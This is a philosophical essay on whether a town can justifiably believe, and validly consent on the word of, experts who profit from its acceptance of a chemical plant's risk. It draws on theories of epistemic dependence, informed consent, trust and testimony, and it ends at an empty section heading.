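# Trusting experts who have a stake in the answer, and whether such trust can make consent informed

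## Accepting a risk on the word of those who create it

People who live with a technical risk, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant or the volunteers in a drug trial, can seldom work out for themselves how large it is, so they rely on experts. Sometimes the only experts who know enough work for the organisation that creates the risk, and that organisation gains if people accept it. Two branches of philosophy bear on this situation. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, covers when a person may believe something because someone else says so. Ethics, especially medical ethics, covers when a person's agreement makes it permissible to expose them to harm, and how much they have to know first.

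In a hypothetical case, a firm plans to build a chemical plant at the edge of a town, where a bad accident could kill people who live nearby. The firm's engineers have calculated how likely such an accident is. Nobody else has the designs or the test results, and nobody in the town could understand them anyway. The firm will make a lot of money, but only if the town approves the plant. It tells the town that the plant is safe, and the town approves it.

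Nothing in the story implies that the firm is lying. Its engineers may be careful, and the plant may be as safe as they say. But a careless or dishonest firm might well have told the town the same thing.

### Depending on experts

The firm's announcement is testimony, which in philosophy means any statement, in court or elsewhere, that a person or an organisation offers to others as true. The engineers are experts. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert in a domain as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. A layperson in a domain lacks both, as the engineers do in heart surgery.

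The town is epistemically dependent, meaning that it has to rely on someone else's knowledge because it can neither gather the evidence nor judge it. The classic treatment is *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985). He starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. The second belief concerns a question close to the town's, but gives the opposite answer. Hardwig can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it is accessible only to people with years of training.

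Are such beliefs irrational, then? Hardwig thinks not, and he offers a formula to show why. Let A be an expert, B a layperson and p some claim. B may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. That, Hardwig argues, can make B's own belief in p rational, even if B

- has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence,
- is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be,
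- cannot assess the merits of A's evidence, and
- may not even understand it.

All four are true of the town. Hardwig defends the formula by arguing that the alternative is absurd. People in any complex culture hold many beliefs this way. If those beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

Hardwig admits that B has an odd kind of reason. When the townspeople learn that the engineers have run tests, the case for the plant's safety is no stronger than before, because the tests that support it already existed. The townspeople have gained only a reason to think that the engineers know what they are talking about. Hardwig concludes that B has no evidence for p at all. Almassi (2007) disagrees in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, arguing that a good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for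 p. Almassi's usage is probably more natural, but the difference matters little for the town. On either account, the town's reasons are about the engineers, not the pipes and valves, and are worthless if the engineers' own reasons are bad.

The best-known part of Hardwig's paper gives a reason why the town should not simply read up on chemical engineering and make up its own mind. With enough talent and time, a person can stop depending on a particular expert, but someone who tried to stop depending on experts altogether would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". Hardwig applies this to patients as well, who should not read a little about their illness and then diagnose themselves. Laypeople may raise good objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good. Asking a second expert about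 the first doesn't restore a layperson's independence either, because the layperson then relies on the second expert's opinion of the first.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, based on an experiment that recorded 47 events involving a short-lived kind of particle. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, after a similar amount of work on the equipment. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If depending on others made belief irrational, even scientists could not rationally believe most of modern science.

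So on Hardwig's view, it is sometimes rational to accept what experts say "passively and uncritically". In a second paper, from 1991, he wrote that such trust has to be "at least partially blind". Kappel (2014) explains in *Believing on Trust* that the trust is blind in the sense that a person's knowledge may rest partly on reasons that the person does not have and only believes others to have. Goldman dislikes the word "blind" because it suggests that a layperson can never be justified in trusting an expert. He points out that a layperson can have reasons for thinking an expert well placed without sharing any of the expert's reasons for the conclusion.

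That is true, and it shows that the trust need not be wholly blind, but part of it still is. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report an argument of Miller's that explains why. Scientists sometimes announce a discovery on defective evidence, and the announcement can look to listeners exactly like one based on good evidence. Someone who believes the well-founded announcement gains knowledge, and someone who believes the other does not, although both have the same evidence about the speaker. The difference lies in the speaker's evidence, which the listener cannot see. The same applies to two towns that each accept a risk on a firm's word, when one firm calculated the risk properly and the other did not.

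Hardwig makes an exception to his rule that laypeople should defer to experts, and it clearly covers the town. Without it, his argument would seem to favour the firm, because the engineers know more and the town's amateur opinion would be worse than theirs. A layperson, he says, can rationally refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is not a disinterested witness, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter less among experts, because they can test a biased colleague's arguments and will discover the bias. A layperson cannot test them, so the dependence that makes deference reasonable in the ordinary case also makes an expert's stake in the answer more damaging.

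Hardwig does not say what a layperson should believe after refusing. When experts disagree and nobody can rank them, he advises suspending belief or, where that is impossible, settling the matter on grounds that one admits are not rational. The town has only one set of experts, all of whom work for the firm, so it has no disagreement to consider. It also cannot rely on its own judgement, for the reasons Hardwig gave.

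### Consent and what makes it valid

The town did not only believe something. It also agreed to something, and the usual standard for agreeing to a risk is informed consent, a doctrine that grew up in medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*, it became dominant in the course of the twentieth century and replaced an older ethos in which patients trusted doctors to decide. In research its founding text is the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, which made voluntary consent essential and called for enough knowledge and comprehension to allow "an understanding and enlightened decision". Since the 1970s writers on medical ethics have worked out the conditions in detail. They usually come to five:

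- capacity: the person is able to make decisions of this kind;
- disclosure: the party seeking consent has told the person the relevant facts;
- understanding: the person has taken those facts in;
- voluntariness: nobody has forced or manipulated the decision;
- the act of consent itself, which may be a signature or merely letting the nurse come near with the syringe.

Consent is valid when it succeeds in releasing another party from a duty not to do something to the person who gives it. Surgeons have a duty not to cut people open. A patient's valid consent lifts that duty for one surgeon and one operation. If the surgeon lied about what the operation was, the signature is still on the form, but the duty has not gone away. Likewise, if the firm has a duty not to expose its neighbours to a serious risk of death, the town's valid consent would lift it. If the consent is not valid, a firm that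 builds on the strength of it wrongs the town, whether or not there is ever an accident. (This carries a medical doctrine over to a plant and treats a whole town as if it were one patient. Whether a group can consent at all is a further problem.)

Informed consent was meant to replace trust, but trust still plays a part in medical decisions. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, remarks that people who join medical studies mostly agree because they trust the researcher who explains the research, not because they understand how it will work. He offers this as a general observation, without figures. If he is right, the town's way of deciding is common even where the rules on consent are strictest.

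### From the town's belief to its consent

Two questions about the town are easy to run together. Is it justified in believing the firm? And is its consent valid?

A town can have good reason to believe a plant is safe and still fail to give valid consent to it. Suppose a public inspectorate with its own engineers reviews the designs, repeats the tests and reports that the plant is safe. The town's belief is then as well founded as a layperson's can be. But if the firm owns the only water supply for miles and threatens to shut it off unless the town agrees, the consent is invalid because the town did not give it freely.

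The reverse case, with no threat and no inspectorate, is harder. The firm publishes everything it knows in plain language and answers every question. The townspeople read none of it and believe the firm because its chairman has an honest face. Their belief is unjustified, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes philosophers who would still count their consent as valid, some because a fair opportunity to understand is enough, others because people who know that they understand poorly may still choose to go ahead. The second group would want the town to admit that it does not know how safe the plant is. Other philosophers hold that people who lack real understanding have not authorised anything. Whether the town's consent is valid depends on what consent requires, and theories of consent differ on that.

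So a doubt about the town's belief does not by itself become a doubt about its consent. Some further premise has to connect them. Step 4 supplies it in the following argument, which is the most direct case against consent like the town's:

1. The people exposed to the risk cannot judge the evidence about it.
2. What they know of the risk comes from a party that gains if they accept it.
3. That party's word, with nothing independent behind it, does not justify a belief about the risk.
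4. Consent to a serious risk is valid only if the person who gives it has a justified grasp of the risk's existence and rough size.
5. So consent given on that word alone is not valid.

The first two steps describe a situation that the town was invented to fit. Together they leave the town with only the firm's word as a basis for judging the risk. Step 3 is an epistemological claim. "Nothing independent" means no inspectorate, no outside engineer with access to the designs, and no record of past performance kept by someone other than the firm. The step goes further than Hardwig, who held that a layperson may reasonably decline to believe an expert with a stake in the answer. According to step 3, a layperson who believes such an expert on the expert's word alone lacks justification.

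Step 4 is an ethical claim, and it doesn't require the townspeople to understand pressure valves. They only need to know that an accident could kill them, and whether the yearly chance is more like one in a hundred or one in a million. Step 4 does, though, require more than the usual conditions for informed consent. *Premature consent and patient duties* examines the view of the philosopher Davis, who distinguishes between having been informed of a fact and being informed of it. Patients have been informed once they have been told the fact and understood it, but they are informed only if they also believe it. Step 4 also requires the belief to be justified. Savulescu and Momeyer defend a similar view in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, arguing that consent should rest on rational beliefs as well as information, and that doctors should help patients reason better. But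 they propose this as an ideal to guide practice, whereas step 4 makes justified belief necessary for consent to count.

If the first four steps are true, the fifth follows. It applies only to consent that rests entirely on the interested party's word, so it does not cover a town with an honest and competent inspectorate. It also does not depend on the plant being dangerous. Even if the plant ran for fifty years without an accident, it would still follow that the firm built it without the town's valid consent.

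## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The townspeople could answer the argument against their consent by saying that they trusted the firm. People often trust one another on weaker evidence than step 3 requires, and nobody thinks them unreasonable. The strength of this reply depends on what trust is and on whether a firm that wants a particular answer can deserve trust.

### Betrayal and disappointment

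Much of the philosophy of trust starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separated trusting people from merely relying on them. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform in a certain way, whatever the reason. People rely on clocks and chairs, and sometimes on their enemies. Trust differs from mere reliance because someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his regular habits, but they were only relying on him. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them.

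Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

Suppose the firm misled the town about the plant. The firm betrayed the town if the town had trusted it, but if the town had only been relying on the firm, the town made a bad forecast.

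Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus something else. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a doubt about this view, because people can rely on someone for purely practical reasons, and trust does not seem to respond to such reasons. Philosophers who hold the view disagree about what the additional element is.

### Four accounts of the extra element

Baier's own answer is that to trust people is to accept that they could harm you while not expecting ill will, or a lack of goodwill, from them. When you trust someone with something valuable, you give them some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded them, even if he meant well. Experts have a great deal of discretion. The firm's engineers decide which tests to run, which results to mention and how small a chance of an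 explosion counts as "safe".

Goodwill may be the wrong motive to look for in an expert, though. As *Demoralising Trust* points out, a doctor who cares too much about being kind might hold back a bad diagnosis, and patients trust their doctors not to do that. The philosopher Richard Holton raised a different objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

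Holton (1994) distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. He describes trust as reliance from the "participant stance", P. F. Strawson's term for the way people regard one another when they are open to feelings such as resentment and gratitude. If you trust a neighbour to water your plants, you rely on her to do it and are ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't. Critics object that this account doesn't explain what would justify feeling betrayed.

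On Katherine Hawley's account, you trust someone to do something if you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to meet it. You distrust her if you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, because he is a bad judge of quantities, and lets you eat the rest. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but he owes you no apology if he eats them himself. If the two of you have been planning tomorrow's lunch together, he may well owe you an apology.

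Hawley's definition does not consider motives. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks this makes it too broad. In his example, a friend promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, then makes the same promise to someone else in your group and turns up because of the second promise. She has done what she promised you, but only by accident, and her arrival is no evidence that you can trust her. Bennett therefore adds the condition that she must act because of her commitment to you.

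The political theorist Russell Hardin (2002) explained trust in terms of self-interest. On his account, I trust you when I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reason to take my interests seriously. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine. It is not enough that we happen to want the same thing. A mechanic who hopes to service a customer's car for the next twenty years has such a reason to repair it properly.

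### Three firms

The accounts come apart when the firm's reasons for honesty vary. Suppose that each of these firms has told the town the truth so far:

- The frightened firm tells the truth only because it fears lawsuits. It wants nothing from the town once the plant has approval.
- The pledged firm has promised in public to tell the town everything it knows about the risk, good or bad. Nobody outside knows why.
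- The long-term firm needs the town's approval again every five years, and its profits depend on the town's still believing it.

(These descriptions treat a firm as if it were a person, which is a simplification.)

On Baier's account, the town can rely on the frightened firm but cannot trust it once it knows the firm's motive. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991), she argues that if people discover you do what they trust you to do only because you fear what they would otherwise do to you, they have good reason to stop trusting you, though they may go on relying on you. Hardin's account also rules out trust here, because a firm that wants nothing further from the town has no relationship to protect. On Holton's account, trust depends on whether the townspeople are ready to feel betrayed. They may be if they don't know the firm's motive, and less ready if they do. Hinchman, in *Disappointed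 Yet Unbetrayed*, goes further and holds that someone who does what you trusted them to do, but only because they were coerced, has betrayed your trust without disappointing it. If fear of the courts counts as coercion, the frightened firm could betray the town without lying to it.

This firm fares better under Hawley's definition. People who assert something take responsibility for its truth, so a firm that calls its plant safe has a commitment, and the town can rely on the firm, which acts out of fear, to meet it. But this reliability may not make the firm trustworthy. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley says that someone who reliably follows a despot's orders under duress is not displaying trustworthiness.

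This matters even if the frightened firm's statements are true, because the firm still has discretion over what it tests and publishes. A court can punish a firm for a false statement far more easily than for failing to run a test. Baier discusses an old-style husband who leaves the children in his wife's care and comes to believe that only fear keeps her to her duties. Baier says that if he has any sense, he will cut his wife's discretion to almost nothing. The town would likewise have to tell the frightened firm exactly which tests to run and which results to publish, but it doesn't know enough chemical engineering to do that.

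The pledged firm is the clearest case of trust on Hawley's account, because it has made an explicit commitment. If the townspeople believe that the promise binds the firm and still refuse to rely on the firm to keep it, they distrust the firm. The case also fits Holton's account easily, because people commonly feel betrayed when a promise is broken. On Hardin's account, the promise matters only if the firm would lose a relationship it wants to keep by breaking it. Bennett would ask whether the firm acts because of its promise. If it publishes a bad test result only because a regulator happened to demand it that week, it has kept its word the way the forgetful friend did. Baier is wary of people who ask for trust. She says that healthy trust rarely needs to be declared, and she counts the words "Trust me!" as a danger signal.

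The long-term firm is Hardin's standard case of trust. Baier would see both reliance and trust in it. Customers can rely on her shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits, and they can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't conflict with his profits. On Hawley's account, the profits don't determine whether customers trust the firm or only rely on it, although they may be a reason to expect the firm to meet its commitment. Holton's account again leaves open whether this is trust or reliance.

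Many philosophers would deny that Hardin has described trust. In *Introduction*, an overview of the literature, Dormandy (2020) gives the example of a house sale. If the buyer signs, the seller feels more relief than gratitude. If the buyer pulls out at the last minute, the seller may be annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Dormandy concludes that when both sides know they are motivated by self-interest, there is only reliance between them.

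She is probably right about the word "trust", but the town wants to know whether to believe what the firm says about its plant, and a good reason to rely on the firm may be enough for that. Bennett, who rejects self-interest as a basis for trust, still thinks someone who distrusts pharmaceutical companies could happily rely on their desire for profit to produce a Covid vaccine quickly.

### When a stake counts in an expert's favour

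The engineers and their employer are interested experts, meaning that they gain or lose depending on whether listeners accept what they say. None of the four accounts supports treating such a stake as a reason for distrust in itself. For Baier, trust can stay rational even when the trusted person has a motive to let you down, provided you are confident that better motives will outweigh it. For Hawley, the commitment matters, and the stake is at most a reason to doubt that the expert will meet it. Holton's account does not address stakes. On Hardin's account, the right kind of stake is what makes trust reasonable.

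So the town has to ask what conduct the firm's stake rewards. The long-term firm has at least two stakes. It has a stake in getting approval now, which gives it a motive to understate the risk. It also has a stake in the town continuing to believe it for decades, which gives it a motive not to be caught understating the risk, but that is not quite the same as a motive to tell the truth.

With some statements the difference is small, because the neighbours would soon catch a lie. If the firm lies about noise or smoke, they will know within a month. A lie about a rare disaster is much harder to detect. Suppose the firm puts the yearly chance of a deadly accident at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand. The chance of forty years without such an accident is 0.999 to the power of 40, or about 96%, so the neighbours will probably never learn from the plant's own record that the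 firm understated the risk a thousandfold. Hardin's kind of interest therefore gives the town a good reason to believe the firm about noise but a poor one to believe it about explosions, unless a leaked memo, an inspection or something else short of an explosion could also reveal the lie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the same weakness with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He takes on only as many of their interests as he must to make them stay. Similarly, the long-term firm needs the town to believe it, whether or not the town is safe.

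Baier suggests that a trust relationship is morally flawed if either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. A firm that counts on its neighbours' gullibility fails this test, because neighbours who learned of this would become less gullible. Reliance on professional pride usually passes, because engineers who know that the townspeople are counting on their pride in careful work will, if anything, take more care.

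### Trusting and deserving trust

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can exist without the other. Trustworthiness also requires more than honesty or goodwill. Baier retells a John Updike story in which a loving father persuades his three-year-old son to jump into a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. Similarly, an honest engineer who makes a mistake in the calculations lets the town down.

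The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust "well-grounded" when the trusted person is in fact trustworthy, and "justified" when the truster has good enough reasons for it. Trust in a skilled fraudster can be justified without being well-grounded. The townspeople who believed an honest firm because of its chairman's face had well-grounded trust, but only by luck.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has argued that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which she calls well-placed trust. In her view, trust does people good only when it goes to those who deserve it, so politicians and companies are pursuing the wrong goal when they ask how to win back the trust they have lost. In a 2013 talk, she mentioned the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. A general rise in trust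 would include more trust in people like him. To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the particular matter at hand.

A firm should therefore aim to be trustworthy and to give the town evidence of this that the town can use, rather than aim to make the town trust it. Publishing more does not necessarily provide such evidence. O'Neill warned in the Reith Lectures that a flood of information only confuses people who cannot sort and assess it, and ten thousand pages of test results would leave the town little better able to judge the firm.

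Baier had already insisted that trust is not always worth having. The members of a death squad may trust one another completely, and a company's cosy family atmosphere can hide that it exploits its workers. She recommends "watchful distrust" for people in a weak position. For a town with a single set of experts, the harder part of following O'Neill's advice is finding evidence of honesty that the firm did not supply.

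### Whether anyone can trust a company

Hawley doubts that it is useful to think of organisations as we think of people, with fears, promises and plans like those of the three firms. She claims that people would lose very little by calling organisations only reliable or unreliable, rather than trustworthy or untrustworthy, though she does not claim to prove that organisations can never be trustworthy.

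A spokesperson who reads out the firm's statement that the plant is safe is only doing her job and does not personally vouch for the plant. Other people drafted, reviewed and signed the statement, and perhaps no single person knows that all of it is true. Hawley compares such a statement to a reading from a complex machine. The people who design, run and maintain the machine are answerable for its accuracy, although none of them asserts what the dial shows. If the firm's statement turns out to be misleading, the townspeople can resent the people responsible for it without knowing their names, just as you can resent whoever sprayed graffiti on your front door.

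Hawley adds that people need the idea of trustworthiness for individuals because individuals owe each other reliability only in some respects, and the idea marks out which ones. Public institutions are different because citizens can require them to be reliable in whatever respects matter. She is less sure that this extends to private bodies, which include the chemical firm.

Bennett replies that a company, unlike a machine, chooses its words. He imagines a resident who wants to know whether a local factory is polluting the water. The resident could test the waste water, study the evidence that the company filed with the regulator, or take the company's word for it. Only a resident who takes the company's word depends on its choosing to tell the truth. Companies also take on commitments by signing contracts or operating under environmental rules, and they can work out what those commitments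 require and act on them. Trusting a company does not always mean trusting its staff. You can stay confident in an organisation after everyone you knew there has left, and you can doubt one full of honest people because you expect its bureaucracy to defeat them.

Bennett concedes part of Hawley's case. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which BP's negligence killed 11 workers, many people were furious with BP itself. If resentment makes sense only towards something that can feel the wrong it has done, their anger may have had the wrong target. That is a problem for extending Holton's account to companies, but not for extending Bennett's, which requires only commitments. Hardin's should extend fairly easily, because companies plainly have interests. It is less clear whether companies can have goodwill. Karen Jones, who developed Baier's account, is willing to say that firms and government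 bodies have wills in a generous sense of the word, but Hawley reports that Baier herself did not think her account could easily cover organisations.

*Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust* (Pouryousefi and Tallant 2022) draws on a survey of 1,034 American households carried out during the 2008 financial crisis. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' trust averaged 2.95 for banks and 2.60 for bankers. Pouryousefi and Tallant argue that if trusting a bank were just trusting its bankers, the two figures should be about the same. They consider the reply that respondents may have meant only that banks were reliable, as when people "trust" a shelf to hold a vase, and they answer it with evidence that people were angry at the banks as well. But Hawley already accepts that people feel betrayed by organisations. She thinks they are mistaken to feel this way, and a survey of their feelings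 cannot show otherwise.

The disagreement matters less than one might expect to someone deciding whether to believe a company. Bennett thinks that, besides the company's announcement of a commitment, the listener needs good grounds for thinking that the company has the commitment and can carry it out. Those grounds will largely be facts about how the company works, such as who checks the engineers' figures and what happens to an engineer who reports a bad result. Hawley would have the town check the same facts.

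The answer matters more for what a company can ask for and what it owes. If Hawley is right, a firm that says "trust us" is asking for something it doesn't need and perhaps can't deserve, and the town should ask for evidence of reliability instead. When a statement proves false, the town's complaint is against particular people, who may be hard to find and may each have done only a small part of the work. If Bennett is right, the company itself has broken a commitment to the town, even if every employee worked honestly.

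The dispute also affects two larger questions: whether trusting a speaker can be a reason to believe what the speaker says, and whether it can make consent valid. If trust can do either for a patient who trusts a surgeon, it might do the same for a town that trusts a company. But if companies can only be reliable or unreliable, the town's belief and consent can rest only on evidence that the company's statements tend to be true.

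## When another person's word is a reason to believe

A visitor who follows a stranger's directions to the station has usually not checked them. Most people think the visitor is justified in believing the stranger. Philosophers of testimony mostly agree, but they disagree about why. The reason matters to the town because the firm, unlike the stranger, gains if people believe it. Whether the town is still justified in believing the firm depends on what justifies the visitor in believing the stranger.

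### Needing grounds to believe a speaker

Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons ultimately come from what the listener has seen, remembered and worked out. Testimony therefore "reduces" to those other sources. The view goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that people believe witnesses and historians only because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between reports and facts. On this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains it, the listener reasons that this speaker, or people like him, have usually been right about such things, so what he is saying now is probably right too.

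That works well for directions, because most visitors have followed many of them and reached the right place. In the town's case, "people like him" are firms that want approval, and "things like that" are claims about rare disasters. Few townspeople have seen even one such claim tested, and forty years without an explosion would be only weak evidence that this one is true.

Reductionists disagree about how specific the listener's reasons have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a global version, which requires reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that nobody can establish this without relying on more testimony. If I check what Alice told me by asking Bill, I then have to check Bill by asking Carly. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability.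 Your friends may be very reliable about which music they like but unreliable about politics. Even if people in the town have been told correct bus times and birthdays all their lives, that gives them almost no evidence about whether chemical firms are reliable.

Fricker is a local reductionist, meaning she thinks listeners need reasons to believe that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular occasion. She says a listener should always assess the speaker, and that anyone who believes without doing so is gullible. Her one concession, according to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), is that listeners may assume by default that a speaker is sincere. A stake in the answer threatens that assumption, so on her view, people listening to the firm have much more to assess than people asking for directions.

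Critics think local reductionism asks too much of everyone. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without being able to assess them. Some psychological research suggests that adults are not very good at spotting false statements either, though other researchers dispute this. If the research is right, and justified belief from testimony requires this skill, people have far less justified belief of this kind than they suppose. That counts against the theory only if people do have plenty of it. Whichever theory is true, the research would also mean that watching the chairman closely while he speaks will not help the townspeople much.

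Reductionists have a better method than watching faces, which is to ask what best explains why the speaker said something. When a New Yorker says that the uptown train goes to Harlem, the best explanation is that she knows it does and wants to help. The firm's announcement has a second possible explanation, that the firm would have called the plant safe whether or not it was. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the best explanation must also be good enough. The townspeople might think honesty slightly more likely than salesmanship and still have little reason to believe the firm.

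Fred Dretske, who analysed knowledge in terms of information, made a similar but sharper claim, that you can't learn something from a person who would have said it whether or not it was true. In his example, an honest wine connoisseur can tell a Medoc from a Chianti by taste but wrongly thinks that both come from Bordeaux. Drinking a Medoc, he tells a novice that it is a Bordeaux. He is right, but he would have said the same about a Chianti, so Dretske concludes that the novice does not know where the wine comes from. The example works only if we grant that the connoisseur himself does know. Honest engineers could be in the same position if their methods would have led them to approve a dangerous plant as well.

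Strict reductionism requires that a listener's reasons for believing testimony not rest ultimately on other testimony. An inspector's report is testimony, so even a town with an inspectorate would need some other ground for trusting the inspectors, such as having watched them shut a plant whose owners had called it safe.

### Believing by default

Non-reductionists think listeners may believe speakers by default. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that if people learned to believe others through experience, belief would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but it is strongest in children, and experience weakens it. C. A. J. Coady argued that testimony must have some connection to the truth. If explorers found Martians whose apparent reports about things in plain view were regularly false, the explorers would have no reason to think the Martians were reporting anything.

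Even if Coady's argument succeeds, it does little to help the town. It concerns a community's statements as a whole, and a language could easily survive even if every firm lied about its plants.

Tyler Burge's version applies to single statements. Under his Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept a statement as true if someone presents it to them as true and they can understand it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". They can have this entitlement without being able to state any reasons. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, traces the steps that support the principle. A message that makes sense normally comes from a rational source, and a rational source is normally sincere. People normally have good reasons for what they sincerely present as true, and what is backed by good reasons is normally true.

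Burge supports the step from rationality to sincerity by remarking that "lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness". That is no doubt true of lying for fun, but a firm that lies to get a profitable plant approved is not crazy. Its statement can make sense, come from a rational source and be false because the source is rational. A stake can also damage the next step without anybody lying, since engineers who want the plant to go ahead may stop testing too early and sincerely call it safe.

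### Whether a stake is a reason for doubt or only a prompt

Philosophers call information a "defeater" if it removes or weakens a belief's justification. Burge's "unless" clause makes an exception for defeaters, so the town needs to know whether the firm's stake is one. The stake might itself be a defeater once the town knows about it, or it might only be a reason to look for one.

There is a good case for calling a speaker's stake in the answer a defeater. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry denies that people have any default reason to believe advertisers, whose main aim is to persuade, or the proverbial used-car salesman, even if nobody has caught him lying. The entry also observes that a speaker with nothing to gain has no rational motive to lie. If that is part of what makes it reasonable to believe strangers, there is less reason to believe a speaker with plenty to gain.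 The stake need not suggest that the plant is dangerous. Similarly, noticing that a thermometer hangs above a radiator gives you a reason to stop consulting it, but not to conclude that the room is cold.

On the other side, nearly everyone who says anything has some stake in being believed. Bakers want to sell the bread they call fresh, and surgeons may earn more if they operate. If a stake were enough to defeat the entitlement, Burge's principle would hardly ever apply. Some stakes give the speaker a reason to be accurate, as when a pilot who says that a plane is fit to fly is about to fly it. The clause also requires *stronger* reasons, and a reason for doubt can be weak. Suppose a stranger gives you directions in the same accent as another stranger who recently misled you. Anyone who knows how little accents reveal about honesty can set that reason aside. On this view, the firm's stake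 should make the townspeople ask whether it would gain by lying and whether anyone would find out. If the answers are reassuring, they may believe the firm.

Some non-reductionists, such as Goldberg and Henderson, already require listeners to stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness. This brings them so close to Fricker that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether they disagree with her about more than a label.

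The two answers seem to fit different stakes. A baker's stake is at most a prompt to look, because his customers will taste the bread. The firm's stake in a claim about explosions looks like a defeater in its own right, because the neighbours would probably never catch a lie. Even if it is only a prompt, the townspeople cannot act on it, because they can't judge the evidence. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it could have found something. So for people with no means of looking, a prompt has the same effect as a defeater, and they lack justification until somebody else has looked for them.

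### Telling as a kind of promise

Defenders of the assurance view give a special role to the fact that the firm addressed the town, which followers of Hume and Burge do not. They build on a pair of cases from Paul Grice, which Faulkner (2020) retells in *Testimony and Trust*. In one, I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, I draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph is evidence even if Mr X finds it lying on a table, but the drawing informs him only if he sees what I mean by it and takes the fact that I mean it as a reason to believe it.

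People don't usually treat someone else's wish that they believe something as a reason to believe it. Richard Moran argues that being told something does give them a reason, because the speaker also makes himself accountable for its truth. The speaker offers an assurance, much as someone who makes a promise offers a guarantee of what he will do.

On Edward Hinchman's version, set out in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), telling someone something invites them to trust you. If someone tells you that it is noon and you don't believe her because you saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post, she has no cause for offence. But if you simply won't take her word, you have slighted her. Someone who overheard her telling another person the time could ignore it without slighting anyone. Speakers can also avoid giving an assurance. Stephen wants his partner Anna to realise that she was cruel to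 her mother, but he dreads the row, so he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna gets evidence of what he thinks, but he has not invited her to rely on him, and she can't hold him to account as she could if he had told her.

Firms can do what Stephen did. A firm that tells the town "the plant is safe" has given its word. If it instead lets a confident internal memo become public, or remarks that its designs reflect industry practice, the town may come to believe the same thing without the firm having promised anything.

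An assurance therefore changes what the town can complain about afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports that Moran and Benjamin McMyler use this to argue for the view. A listener who accepts an assurance can acquire a right to complain if it proves false, which ordinary evidence doesn't give. Jennifer Lackey doubts that any of this bears on what to believe. In her example, Evelyn eavesdrops as a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging testimony. Only you received an assurance, yet it is hard to see how your belief is any better supported than hers. Likewise, a reporter from the next town who overhears the firm's announcement seems to have as much reason to believe it as the residents do, even if only they can complain if it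 proves false.

Hinchman thinks that accepting a speaker's invitation to trust gives a listener a reason to believe only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence to the contrary that the listener ought to have. Because this includes evidence the listener ought to have but doesn't, residents who never asked who paid for a reassuring study can't defend their trust by saying they knew of no stake. But Hinchman doesn't require positive evidence of trustworthiness, so much depends on whether a stake counts as evidence against it, which is the earlier question about defeaters.

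### What the speaker wants and what the listener wants

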